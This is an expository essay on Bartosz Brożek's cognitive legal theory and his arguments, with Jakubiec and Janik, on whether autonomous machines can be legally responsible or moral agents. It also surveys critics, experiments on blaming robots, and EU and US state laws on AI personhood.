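# Bartosz Brożek on law, legal responsibility and artificial minds

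## Who is Bartosz Brożek, and how does he think lawyers reach decisions?

Bartosz Brożek (born 1977) is a Polish philosopher of law and cognitive scientist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He argues that law rests on how people ordinarily understand one another's minds, and he has used that idea to ask whether machines can answer for their actions and whether courts may rely on their decisions. He holds doctorates in law and philosophy, according to the author note to Brożek and Hage's *Law and Mind*. In May 2024, when he was vice-dean of the law faculty and director of the university's Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies, the Jagiellonian University (2024) named him Vice-Rector for University Development for the 2024–2028 term. Copernicus Festival's short biography, *Bartosz Brożek*, lists him in that post. His early books, such as *Defeasibility of Legal Reasoning*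 (2004) and *Methods of Legal Reasoning* (2006, with Jerzy Stelmach), belong to logic and analytical legal theory. The cognitive sciences became central to his later work, above all *The Legal Mind*, which appeared in Polish in 2018 and in English in November 2019 (dated 2020 on its title page).

### Folk psychology and the law

Folk psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict people's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires, intentions and free will to them. A driver who sees a pedestrian glance at the traffic and step off the kerb assumes that she wants to cross and believes the car will stop. Lawyers use much the same vocabulary. As Brożek and Hage, in *Between Law and the Cognitive Sciences*, put it in introducing their 2021 handbook, legal notions of intent, voluntariness and guilt are more detailed versions of the common ones, and this is why people without legal training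 can broadly understand what the law asks of them. (Jaap Hage is a legal philosopher at Maastricht University.)

The two levels here are the concepts people use to talk about each other's minds and, beneath them, the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Many of these mechanisms are unconscious and emotional, and they also explain why people came to have those concepts. The levels do not match, because people think they decide consciously, freely and on the basis of settled beliefs, while psychologists and neuroscientists describe decisions as mostly unconscious and raise doubts about the common understanding of the will. Brożek and Hage conclude that law depends on an "essentially flawed picture" of the human mind.

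They accept the tension as permanent and hope that it will be fruitful. They don't call for new laws written in the language of neuroscience, because hardly anyone could understand such laws well enough to be guided by them. The 2017 paper on machines that Brożek wrote with Marek Jakubiec rests on the same premise, that legal responsibility is tied to folk psychology.

*Normative folk psychology and legal practice* sets out the view that folk psychology serves mainly to regulate behaviour, and only secondarily to explain and predict it. On this view, people also shape each other by ascribing intentions to each other. If that is right, the mismatch between the two levels matters less than Brożek and Hage suppose, because an accusation can change what someone does next even if it describes nothing in that person's brain.

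### Hunch, intuition and insight

*The Legal Mind* (Brożek, 2020) is about the lower level, meaning what goes on in a lawyer's head between reading a case and deciding it. Brożek argues that three mechanisms work together: intuition, imagination and language. Lawyers share these with everyone else, including mathematicians and carpenters, who have trained them on different material.

Brożek begins the book's first chapter, *Intuition*, with Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Houston who published a lecture on the judicial "hunch" in 1929. Hutcheson had left university thinking of a judge's intellect as a "cold logic engine". As a judge, he found that in difficult cases he went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a feeling that connected the question with a decision. He gave his reasoning afterwards, in the written opinion. He had also known judges who made sound decisions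 but rarely gave the reasons that higher courts accepted for them.

Brożek uses Hutcheson's report to distinguish two abilities that Hutcheson treated as one. Psychologists call them intuition, which is a quick sense of which side is right, and insight, which is the discovery of an unexpected solution that fits what is already known. The report is one judge's account of himself, and Brożek does not treat it as proof.

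Brożek uses "intuition" to mean a fast, automatic judgment based on experience. It is unconscious only in a modest sense, since a person could in principle work through most of the same steps deliberately. He illustrates it with two versions of the Wason selection task, a four-card puzzle from psychology. In the first, each card has a drink on one side and "adult" or "minor" on the other, and the visible faces read "minor", "lemonade", "adult" and "beer". Asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that beer drinkers should be adults, most people pick "beer" and "minor" at once. In the second, each card has a colour on one side and a number on the other, the visible faces are "yellow", "6", "brown" and "3", and the rule is that a brown card has an even number on its other side. The logic is identical, but about 90 per cent of people miss the right answer, which is "brown" and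 "3". The first version is easier because people have known about under-age drinking since childhood, whereas they have no experience of rules linking colour with parity.

Brożek also explains why intuition is so quick, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Patients with injuries to one part of the frontal lobes may keep normal memory, language and perception but still behave badly towards other people. Damasio thinks they have lost access to learned emotional signals that mark possible actions as good or bad before deliberation starts. On this view, a lawyer's intuition is a trained emotional reaction, and a layman facing a contract dispute is like someone looking at the coloured cards.

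Insight is the sudden arrival of a new solution when no immediate answer is available or answers conflict. It usually follows a dead end, comes with surprise, and involves seeing the problem differently. It can be modest, as when a law student realises in an examination that the claim should rest on unjust enrichment, not breach of contract. Researchers study insight with small puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"), and brain scans show a burst of activity in the right temporal lobe when the answer comes. Intuition also seems to draw mainly on the right hemisphere, so Brożek favours the hypothesis that insight and intuition are linked. On this view, the brain tries out familiar patterns on the problem while a person is stuck, and insight comes when one of them works in an altered or unusual form. The evidence concerns word puzzles, though,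 and extending it to supreme court judges is an analogy.

### Imagination and language

Theories of legal reasoning seldom mention imagination, which Brożek (2019), in *Imagination*, calls the "missing piece of the puzzle". He means mental simulation, the partial replaying of seeing, moving and feeling when nothing is there to see or do. Brożek (2020), in *Legal Interpretation*, describes an experiment that connects simulation with language. Participants held down a button to read a sentence, then pressed a button nearer the body if the sentence made sense and one farther away if it did not. They responded faster to meaningful sentences that described movement towards the body than to those that described movement away, as if they had begun to act out what they read. Brożek infers from this experiment, and from studies of brain damage and brain stimulation, that people understand concrete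 language by simulating its content.

Legal language is rarely concrete. Two English speakers are unlikely to picture the same thing when they read "strict liability". Brożek proposes three procedures for such expressions: exemplification (finding cases that the words do or do not cover), paraphrase (restating the whole provision in other terms) and embedding (checking how well a paraphrase fits the rest of what one knows). Given a rule that bans vehicles from a park, a lawyer asks whether it covers a car, a bicycle or a scooter. She can paraphrase it as a ban on anything with an engine, or as one that also covers bicycles and scooters. Neither reading contradicts other law, but the first fits better with the principle that doubtful cases go in favour of liberty, and with the aim of protecting the environment. Examples are the basis of this scheme, and Brożek calls theories and argument forms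 a scaffolding around them.

Language makes the scaffolding possible. Katarzyna Žák Krzyžanková, a legal theorist at Charles University in Prague, gives a full account of this part of the theory in *Brożek Bartosz. Umysł prawniczy* (2022), her review of the Polish edition. People who share a language come to sort the world in similar ways, so they can criticize each other's thinking. They can also build theories, which are consistent and ideally complete sets of sentences about a field, and compare rival ones. Legal theories partly make up what they describe, so a doctrine of negligence, for example, changes what negligence is.

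### The snail in the ginger beer

Brożek's best example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*. In 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue ginger beer and ice cream at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She had already eaten some when a decomposed snail came out of the bottle. She suffered shock and gastritis and claimed £500 from the manufacturer, Mr Stevenson. At the time, compensation for a defective product depended on a contract, and she had none with the manufacturer or the café because her friend had paid. In 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in her favour by three votes to two.

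In *Intuition*, Brożek analyses the decision. The judges must have felt that someone should answer for the harm, and that feeling is intuition. But a trained lawyer would also have felt inclined to follow the settled rule about contracts. He thinks the conflict was resolved by the insight that liability could be seen as already present in the structure of English law, so that a ruling for Mrs Donoghue completed the pattern of principles and precedents. This insight too was only a feeling, a sense of fit, and it did not count publicly until somebody turned it into an argument.

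Lord Atkin did that, and his speech also illustrates the three procedures of the 2020 article. He treated the decided cases as instances of a general duty of care (exemplification). He restated the command to love one's neighbour as a duty not to injure one's neighbour, and then restated "neighbour" as anyone so closely affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind (paraphrase). He presented the result as something English law must already contain (embedding).

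The reading is persuasive, but if judges write their reasons after they have decided, as Hutcheson says, a published speech is poor evidence of how they decided, and that is what Brożek has to work with. He admits that one can only attempt a reconstruction of *Van Gend en Loos*, the 1963 judgment in which the European Court of Justice allowed a Dutch importer to rely directly on the Treaty of Rome. Two judges with comparable training also dissented in *Donoghue*, so even a strong sense of fit does not settle who is right.

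### Using the mechanisms well

The last part of the book moves from how lawyers think to how they should think. In *Structure* (2019), Brożek argues that legal thinking combines top-down and bottom-up problem-solving. In *Substance* (2019), he starts from Kant and contrasts ideal standards of rationality with how people actually think. He holds that elaborate theories of rational law and morality are useful as "signposts" that direct and organise thought.

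The Polish edition has a single chapter on rationality in place of these two, and Žák Krzyžanková lists six principles from it: lawyers should train their intuition on many cases, consciously check what it suggests, imagine concrete examples of a provision, vary their details, prefer unified theories to ad hoc fixes, and work out alternative conclusions to compare with their own. The chapter also describes ideal judges of several schools, including a Kantian and a Benthamite. Imagining their verdicts helps lawyers shape their intuitions and test conclusions they have already reached. All of this is meant to make a right answer more likely, but it doesn't guarantee one.

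### How reliable are lawyers' intuitions?

Brożek includes the second principle, caution, because experiments have repeatedly shown lawyers making systematic mistakes. He reports these studies fairly in *Intuition*, although they are evidence against his view.

The best-known experiment is by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. They gave judges a case in which a company's truck had hit an electrician because its brakes were faulty. The company had skipped the compulsory inspections. The electrician spent months in hospital, would need a wheelchair permanently, and asked for damages without naming a sum. Half of the judges read only this, while the others also read that the company had asked for dismissal on the ground that his losses did not exceed $75,000, which would have put the case in a different court. The request was plainly hopeless, and the figure should have had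 no influence. Yet the first group awarded $1,249,000 on average and the second $882,000, or 29 per cent less. Psychologists call this shift towards an irrelevant number "anchoring".

In another study, attorneys estimated how *Jones v. Clinton*, the lawsuit against the American president, would end. They thought a settlement more likely than an outcome "other than a judicial verdict", which cannot be right, because a settlement is one such outcome. In a third study, participants read about a drunk driver's trial, with one side's argument in vivid language and the other's in abstract terms. Their first verdicts did not depend on which side had the vivid argument, but when asked again after 48 hours, they leaned towards that side.

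Brożek replies that such results are due more to the tasks than to intuition. The mental shortcuts behind the errors usually work. For example, someone asked whether Chicago or Baltimore is larger picks the city she has heard more about, which is the right answer. The shortcuts lead to frequent and systematic mistakes only when the problem is unusual, such as one that requires statistics or formal logic.

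The *Jones* study fits this reply well, since "other than a judicial verdict" is an experimenter's category that no practising lawyer would need. The truck case fits it badly, because trial judges routinely put a figure on injuries and defendants file hopeless motions all the time. Brożek could answer that estimating sums is unusual for the evolved human mind, and he does at one point define the unusual in that way, but this changes the meaning of "typical". When he explains why experienced lawyers have good intuitions, a typical problem is one they have often met in practice. If it is instead one that the species has often met, then setting damages and prison terms and weighing statistical evidence all fall outside the range where intuition is safe, and these tasks make up a good part of what courts do.

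People also learn from practice only when they can see their mistakes. A carpenter finds out whether the staircase holds, but a judge who awards $882,000 instead of $1,249,000 may never learn that anything went wrong.

In *Intuition*, Brożek accepts that a strong need for cognitive closure produces errors in typical situations too. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski used this term for the wish for a definite answer, whatever it is. People with a strong need seize on the first clear explanation and ignore what comes later. Brożek's claim holds up best in a narrower form, that experienced lawyers can usually trust their sense of which side is right in familiar disputes but should distrust their sense of amounts.

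### Does the reasoning do any work?

A more radical doubt comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 model of moral judgment, in which the verdict appears in the mind at once and without effort, and reasoning follows to defend it. Reasoning can produce its own verdict only rarely, when the first intuition is weak and there is time to deliberate. Brożek thinks moral and legal thinking are similar enough for the model to apply to law. In that case, he says, all the learned volumes on legal reasoning would be manuals of rhetoric, useful for defending decisions that lawyers had already made by other means.

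Brożek thinks Haidt goes too far, and in *Intuition* he gathers three objections from other writers. First, earlier reasoning often shapes present intuition, and people do reflect when they face real dilemmas. Second, people can correct a first reaction after thinking about it. Third, a judgment with a non-rational origin is not necessarily non-rational itself, because it remains open to debate. The first two objections concern how often people reason, and Haidt could accept much of them. The third would stand even if Haidt were right about the psychology, because under it a decision is assessed by whether it survives argument, not by where it came from. Brożek and his co-authors later proposed a two-part AI system modelled on the mind, with the same division between a fast process that produces answers and an explicit one that defends them.

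### Reviews, and the case against legal concepts

Žák Krzyžanková admires the book. She thinks it refutes the image of lawyers as wholly rational and objective decision-makers, and she values the chance to check old speculations about interpretation against evidence. She finds most of the argument hard to dispute. That assessment is generous, given the truck case.

She doubts Brożek's reading of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer as someone who saw language as dialogical. She also regrets the absence of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described hypotheses arriving in flashes of insight long before the brain scans. Her deeper objections concern language. Brożek writes that societies without language already had conceptual maps for sorting behaviour, and she asks whether such maps, or any thought, can exist without words. She also points out that a lawyer's experience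 consists largely of cases read and discussed, so legal intuition has passed through language before it becomes automatic. This leaves the three mechanisms in place but makes the line between them less clear. Lord Atkin's sense of what fitted English law, for example, almost certainly depended in part on the language in which he had learned it.

Brożek has since moved further from concepts. In *A disenchantment of legal concepts* (2025), he notes that philosophers and psychologists have several, often incompatible, theories of what a concept is. He accepts that one may speak of concepts as existing, but thinks legal scholars would understand more, and solve more pressing problems, if they ignored legal concepts and concentrated on building, revising, comparing and applying theories. He says they already do this, despite appearances.

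Ten years earlier, Brożek had seemed to take a different view. The Danish jurist Alf Ross had imagined a tribe that used the word "tû-tû" for the state of people who had broken certain taboos and needed purification. Ross argued that legal terms that similarly link facts to legal consequences refer to nothing and merely help to present the rules. Brożek replied in *On tû-tû* that such concepts are essential for organising and generating legal knowledge. The two positions are compatible if a concept like ownership functions only as part of a theory, as the book already suggested. Jakubiec (2021), a frequent co-author of Brożek's, took a different approach in *Legal Concepts as Mental Representations*, arguing that legal concepts are best understood as representations in the mind, which the cognitive sciences can therefore help to explain.

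## Can a machine be legally responsible for what it does?

In *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, Brożek and Marek Jakubiec (2017) apply to machines the idea that law rests on folk psychology. They ask whether a machine can be a legal agent, an entity that the law can hold responsible for its own actions. They answer that a parliament could enact such responsibility, but that it would have no practical effect, at least for now.

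Most liability rules require a person who was at fault, or who could foresee and control what happened, but a machine that learns can cause harm without any such person. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, gives an example from German contract law. A software agent cannot itself be liable for breaking a contract, so if the operator shows that they violated no duty of their own, the other party bears the loss. Some lawyers propose closing such gaps by making the machine itself legally responsible.

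Brożek and Jakubiec take their definition of an autonomous machine from the researchers Stan Franklin and Art Graesser. Such a machine responds to its environment in good time, controls its own actions without anyone else directly controlling them, pursues goals and runs continuously. A self-driving car qualifies. Because the definition is only a minimum, their conclusion also applies to more advanced machines that learn, converse and seem to have a character, even an android that people mistake for a colleague.

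### Restrictivism, permissivism and the rival papers

Brożek and Jakubiec reject both restrictivism and permissivism. Restrictivists hold that machines can never be legally responsible because they lack properties such as free will or consciousness. Permissivists hold that the law can make anything a legal person or a legal agent, even a stone or a comet. History seems to support permissivism, since legal systems have denied personality to slaves and granted it to the Whanganui river in New Zealand.

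They challenge restrictivism with an argument by Jaap Hage, whose paper appeared in the same journal issue. Hage thinks restrictivists treat intention and free will as things that exist in people independently of what anyone thinks. In everyday life, nobody tests for them. People assume that a neighbour who slams a door meant to, and drop the assumption only if they learn of a draught or a threat. Intention and free will are things people attribute to each other, and nothing prevents people from attributing them to a machine too.

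Brożek's chapter "The Troublesome 'Person'", also from 2017, extends this point to human beings. Waltermann cites it and the legal theorist Hans Kelsen to support the view that law can construct the category of natural persons, like its other categories, as it likes. If law constructs even a human being's legal personality, a machine cannot be denied legal personality merely because law would have to construct it.

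Hage also rejects the idea that humans, unlike machines, deserve to be liable because they could have acted differently. Suppose a driver causes an accident while his children quarrel in the back seat. Given every fact about him and every law of nature, the accident either had to happen or was chance. We can say "he could have braked" if we leave out some facts, such as the quarrel, but that judgment depends on which facts we choose to ignore. Hage therefore justifies liability by its consequences. It may improve the behaviour of the agent or of others, or satisfy people who want agents to bear the consequences of their acts. A simple program would not react to being held liable, though its programmer might. A more sophisticated program could take its own liability into account. Hage leaves open whether holding programmers and users liable would work better.

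Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in the same issue, agree that the law could make machines legal persons, but think this would be unwise. They worry that people would use machines to shield themselves from claims. Their example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the House of Lords found no rule that made the states pay instead. A robot with legal personality and no money could leave its victims unpaid too.

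Waltermann replies that the law can hold several parties liable for the same harm. If a driver injures a pedestrian and a doctor then makes the injury worse, both may have to pay. A statute could let a victim claim the whole sum from either the machine or its manufacturer. This answers the worry that the machine's liability would shield the manufacturer, but if the manufacturer is liable for the whole sum, it's unclear what the machine's liability adds.

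Both older lines of argument are still in use. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think current neural networks probably lack. They also warn of the consequences of letting AI systems operate as artificial legal persons.

Brożek and Jakubiec regard Hage and the Bryson group as permissivists who only add a test of costs and benefits. Brożek and Jakubiec think the concept of responsibility itself contains an obstacle to holding machines legally responsible.

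### The party of brain states

The obstacle depends on a distinction that the American jurist Roscoe Pound drew in 1910 between law in books, the rules as written, and law in action, the rules that people observe and courts enforce. Brożek and Jakubiec agree with the permissivist about law in books. But they argue that a rule becomes law in action only if the people it binds can understand it, and that people understand conduct through folk psychology.

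In one thought experiment, the Solemn Party of Eliminative Materialism wins an election and sets out to remove every reference to immaterial things from the law. The criminal code now requires raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain instead of intention, recklessness or negligence, and it excuses people with raised levels of the hormone oxytocin instead of people who acted in self-defence. The authors say the result would be chaos even if the science were perfect, because nobody could understand the new law.

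The example is convincing for the people a law is meant to guide, because a person deciding whether to hit an intruder cannot consult her oxytocin level. But it doesn't follow that the public must see a mind in everything on which the law places a burden. The authors' other example of incomprehensible law, tax law, weakens their argument. Taxpayers often need specialist advisers to follow it, as the authors point out, but it is plainly law in action.

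Brożek and Jakubiec think folk psychology can change. They cite a study by Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng of how newspapers explained mass murder. Chinese-language reporters mentioned the killer's circumstances, such as his recent dismissal and a hostile supervisor, while American reporters described his short temper and mental instability. If people learn such habits of explanation from their culture, the habits can change, and Brożek and Jakubiec accept that robots might one day become full moral and legal agents.

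### Mr Y

In the second thought experiment, Mr Y is intelligent, helpful and good company, and his friends feel sorry for him when his hot-headed employer mistreats him. Then they discover that he is an android. His algorithms calculate a suitable reaction to every social situation and hide how much better he is at chess than his friends. Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would now treat him differently. They would see no reason for sympathy, because he feels no pain, or for gratitude, because helping them required no sacrifice. They would blame him no more than they would blame a falling stone. Brożek and Jakubiec conclude that the same must be true of machines that resemble people less.

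They expect the objection that people see intentions even in moving triangles and circles. They reply that people do this only briefly, and that as children grow older, they become less inclined to see robots as living agents.

The story has two weaknesses. It tells readers that Mr Y feels nothing, which his friends would have no easy way of knowing. He has also deceived them, which may explain some of their coldness. People might react less sharply to a machine that had never passed for human, so Mr Y is not a safe basis for conclusions about all other machines.

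Brożek and Jakubiec's argument is also in tension with their rejection of restrictivism. Mr Y's friends withdraw their sympathy because he lacks real feelings and real choice, which is how a restrictivist reasons. Brożek and Jakubiec can report this reaction without sharing it, and they say that their claim is "descriptive and conceptual", not normative. But then they are asking the law to follow a way of thinking that they consider philosophically mistaken.

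### Why companies are no precedent

Courts hold companies, states and hospitals liable even though they, like machines, have no minds, but Brożek and Jakubiec argue that this liability always stems from human acts. If a patient catches an infection in hospital, nobody may be able to say which employee caused it, but somebody's act or omission did. Suing the hospital is convenient because it is easy to identify and has more money than an employee. They call this kind of liability a "prosthesis" that helps the law do justice among human beings.

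They find support in criminal law, which is stricter about requiring a human wrongdoer. Germany does not prosecute companies. France and Poland, on their account, do so only when someone has identified the individual who committed the offence on the company's behalf. An autonomous machine has no such person behind it, so people would have to regard it as a real actor. Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar distinction in Polish civil law. A company acts through the people on its governing bodies, and AI has no such bodies, so the law cannot simply extend the rules on companies to it.

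The traceability reply still holds against the objection that people also design, train and deploy machines. The objection is that if an unidentified nurse is enough to connect an infection with human conduct, an unidentified engineer might seem enough to connect a crash with it. But what the nurse does at work counts as the hospital's own act, while what the engineer did last year is only a cause of what the car does today.

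The argument is less convincing for companies run by software. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, mentions Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban on AI personhood conflicts with the legal personality of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. People set up such a company, but software may make its later decisions. If courts enforced its contracts and debts in the ordinary way, there would be law in action without a human act behind each decision. Brożek and Jakubiec could answer that the company's decisions can still be traced to its founders, but a robot's actions can be traced in much the same way to the people who deploy it.

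### Can the law do without a mind?

Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, seems to show that a machine can be legally responsible. Ziemianin explains that Polish law bases liability for damage on either fault or risk, and that liability based on risk may require a person to pay for harm done by someone or something else, such as an animal. People understand such rules without asking what anyone intended. This refutes the claim that every working rule of liability depends on ascribing mental states to whoever pays. Still, the people and companies who pay can understand the rule and take precautions, which is much of the reason for having it.

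The Whanganui River is a weaker counterexample. People act for it in legal matters, and nobody holds it responsible for floods. In Ecuador, where the constitution gives rights to nature, residents won a case in 2011 against a provincial government whose roadworks were damaging a watershed. These rights work in practice, but they make nature a legal person, not a legal agent. Brożek and Jakubiec don't deny that non-human things can have rights.

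The medieval criminal trials of animals, which Waltermann mentions, come closer, because the animal itself was the defendant. Brożek and Jakubiec can reply that people in the past did see animals as actors. This is fair, but it could make their theory irrefutable, because they could explain whether any law on non-human agents failed or succeeded by deciding afterwards whether folk psychology had room for it. To test the theory, one would have to measure people's attitudes before the law came into force.

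A modest form of machine liability would probably work. Each delivery robot could have a registration number and an insured fund, and a pedestrian it injured could sue the robot by number and collect from the fund. Most people would understand this at once. Brożek and Jakubiec could reasonably reply that such a robot is only a label on a pot of money, not a genuine agent, but then their argument would give no reason to reject the fund. The argument is much stronger against blame and punishment, because most people would wonder what it meant if a court convicted a delivery robot of malicious wounding.

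### From "would not" to "cannot"

The abstract of the 2017 paper says that autonomous machines "cannot be granted the status of legal agents", but its next sentence calls this "quite possible" in a technical sense. So "cannot" must mean that the grant would have no effect. The brain-state law has no effect because people don't understand it, whereas Mr Y's friends understand what it would mean to blame him and are unwilling to do so. The paper treats "communal understanding and acceptance" as though the two went together, but people often understand laws that they find absurd, and courts enforce some of those laws.

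Unlike its authors, Waltermann reads the argument as a normative one, on which the law should not make machines responsible because such rules would stray too far from ordinary life and fail. She says that whether they would fail is an empirical question nobody has yet answered. She guesses that they could succeed, partly because people readily treat things as having intentions and partly because law influences how people see the world. The second reason fits the view of folk psychology as a way of regulating behaviour. If accusations shape conduct, a few decades of lawsuits against robots might change how people think of robots.

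Hage accepts the fact on which Brożek and Jakubiec rely, that most people do not see machines as real agents, and infers that punishing a machine would give people little satisfaction. But he weighs this against other consequences, such as safer machines. Brożek and Jakubiec need this consequence to outweigh all the others. For that they would have to show that a rule without public sympathy could not be enforced, and they do not. Their argument does support the prediction that full responsibility, with guilt and blame, would have little place in legal practice as long as public attitudes remain as they describe them.

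### What legislators have done

In February 2017, six months before the paper appeared, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and the idea has not become EU law. Ziemianin reports that a 2019 Commission document judged legal personality for AI unnecessary because existing persons should bear the responsibility. A 2018 Polish strategy document objected that nobody had worked out whether a robot would have its own money or need an entry in a register. These objections are practical, much like Bryson's. The Parliament's proposal concerned compensation, where the argument from folk psychology is weakest.

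EU law has since concentrated on people and companies. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help victims prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the think tank interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle is autonomous enough. Such laws make machine responsibility less necessary, but they don't show whether it would work.

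Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personality for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and says that four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The North Dakota law hardly counts, because legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person", as Liebman shows. Idaho's law of 2022 denies personhood to AI, animals, natural features and inanimate objects, and Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Tennessee's legislature had passed its bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). In Oklahoma the House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In September a Kentucky representative, Adrielle Camuel, proposed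 a bill under which AI could not be a person or be used as a shield from criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Most of the sponsors' reasons differ from Brożek's. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that he wants to stop companies from blaming a car crash on their software, which is Bryson's worry about liability shields. Maynard also says, in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a study of legislative history that also draws on conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators judged personhood by genetics, which is a form of restrictivism.

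The bans are consistent with Brożek and Jakubiec's conclusion but don't support their argument. They mainly concern legal personality, which is broader than responsibility for one's own actions. They also have no end date, whereas Brożek and Jakubiec limit their conclusion to the present. If a grant of legal agency to machines were bound to remain law in books, nobody would need a statute to prevent it. Utah's legislators evidently thought that an official might one day recognise a machine as a person and that the decision would have effects.

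## Can a machine be a moral agent, and do people treat machines as agents?

Mr Y's friends stop blaming him once they learn he is an android, and Brożek and Jakubiec infer that a law holding such machines responsible would have no effect. In *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, Brożek and Janik (2019) consider the moral question separately from the legal one and conclude that machines cannot be moral agents, "at least at the current stage of their development".

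### Ideal agents and human practices

They begin with two philosophical models of a moral agent. Kant's agent follows principles supplied by reason, whatever he feels. The utilitarian agent, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, works out how much pleasure and pain each possible act would cause and chooses the one with the best balance. No human being can be either, because people favour their friends and cannot foresee how an act will affect everyone. A machine doesn't favour friends and calculates far faster, so it could come closer to both ideals than a person can.

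Brożek and Janik find this ironic, but they do not conclude that machines make better moral agents than people. A standard that no human meets cannot be the one people use when they praise and blame each other. Brożek and Janik therefore turn to actual moral practices, which they describe as complex, dependent on culture and guided by intuition. This description fits Haidt's model of moral judgment, which Brożek and Jakubiec had used two years earlier. In that model, children acquire moral reactions by imitating older children and adults, much as they learn to ride a bicycle.

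Brożek and Janik derive two conditions of moral agency from these practices. The internal condition is that emotions drive the agent's behaviour. They think a machine without emotions could not take a full part in moral life. For example, it might have a rule to apologise after breaking a promise but miss the occasions when an apology would make things worse. The external condition appears to be that other people recognise the entity as a moral agent. In their view, existing AI met neither condition. They also think that as machines become more human-like and better able to take part in moral life, people will be more likely to recognise them as moral agents.

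Part of this argument is dated, because it is aimed at a machine that applies abstract rules. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and pick up many reactions that nobody stated as a rule. In this they resemble Brożek's lawyer with a trained intuition more than Kant's agent. Brożek and Janik could answer that a system that produces an angry reply is not angry. But they require emotion because they think a machine cannot fully take part in moral practices without it. If some machine did so without feeling anything, they would need another reason to require emotion.

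### Does moral agency require feeling?

Some philosophers think moral agency requires neither emotion nor consciousness. On their view, a moral agent must be able to recognise morally relevant facts, act on reasons and change its conduct in response to criticism. These abilities do not obviously depend on feeling. Someone who returns a lost wallet on principle, without any warmth towards the owner, has still acted rightly. People also blame each other without first checking each other's inner states, and Hage made the same point about intention and free will.

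Opponents reply that an entity that has never felt pain cannot understand why inflicting it is wrong. It could obey a rule against cruelty but would not know why the rule matters. This is a serious objection to calling a machine wise or good, but it less clearly rules out agency, since people can understand many harms they have never suffered.

If the reply succeeds, a machine need not meet the internal condition to act rightly or wrongly, though the external condition still applies. Even then, blaming a machine wouldn't give people everything they want from blame, because a victim usually hopes for remorse as well as better behaviour, and a machine without feelings can offer only better behaviour.

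Brożek and Jakubiec could accept much of the reply. They wrote in 2017 that the capacity for emotion is part of the everyday picture of an agent but is not the only basis for ascribing responsibility. They also declined to adopt either Bentham's or Kant's criterion. For them, the question is whether people in fact require those they hold responsible to have feelings, which psychologists can investigate.

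### The evidence cited in 2017

Brożek and Jakubiec had little evidence about machines. The moving triangles and circles they discussed come from a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. The objection that people see intentions only briefly holds for shapes on a screen, but people now talk to chatbots every day. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes users who keep up friendships and romances with characters on apps such as Replika. It also mentions Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought a lawyer for it.

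The finding about children and robots comes from a 2006 study by Sandra Okita and Daniel Schwartz. Brożek and Jakubiec took older children's reluctance to see robots as alive as a sign that people learn from their culture not to see robots as intentional agents. But a ten-year-old may know that a robot dog isn't alive and still think it is trying to find the ball. The study also used entertainment robots from twenty years ago.

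Morris and Peng's comparison of murder reports concerned human killers, so it gives no information about whether any culture counts machines as agents.

### Do people blame robots?

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could take "his own decisions". He knew about the pollution in only some versions. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

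Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the employee and the company, and they thought its action was about as wrong. Their judgements depended far more on whether Jarvis knew what he was doing than on whether he was a robot, an employee or a company. The experimenters also offered weaker descriptions, such as "had information" or "knew" in quotation marks, to check whether people were speaking metaphorically. Participants did not favour these for the robot.

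However, the story said whether Jarvis knew, so the knowledge ratings partly reflect what people had read. Ratings of desire are a better test because the story never mentioned it. The robot also scored about the same as the others on desire, although all the averages were low.

Participants did, however, blame the robot somewhat less than the employee in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less if people fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, this result gives Brożek and Jakubiec some support, since the cases with victims are the ones that reach a court.

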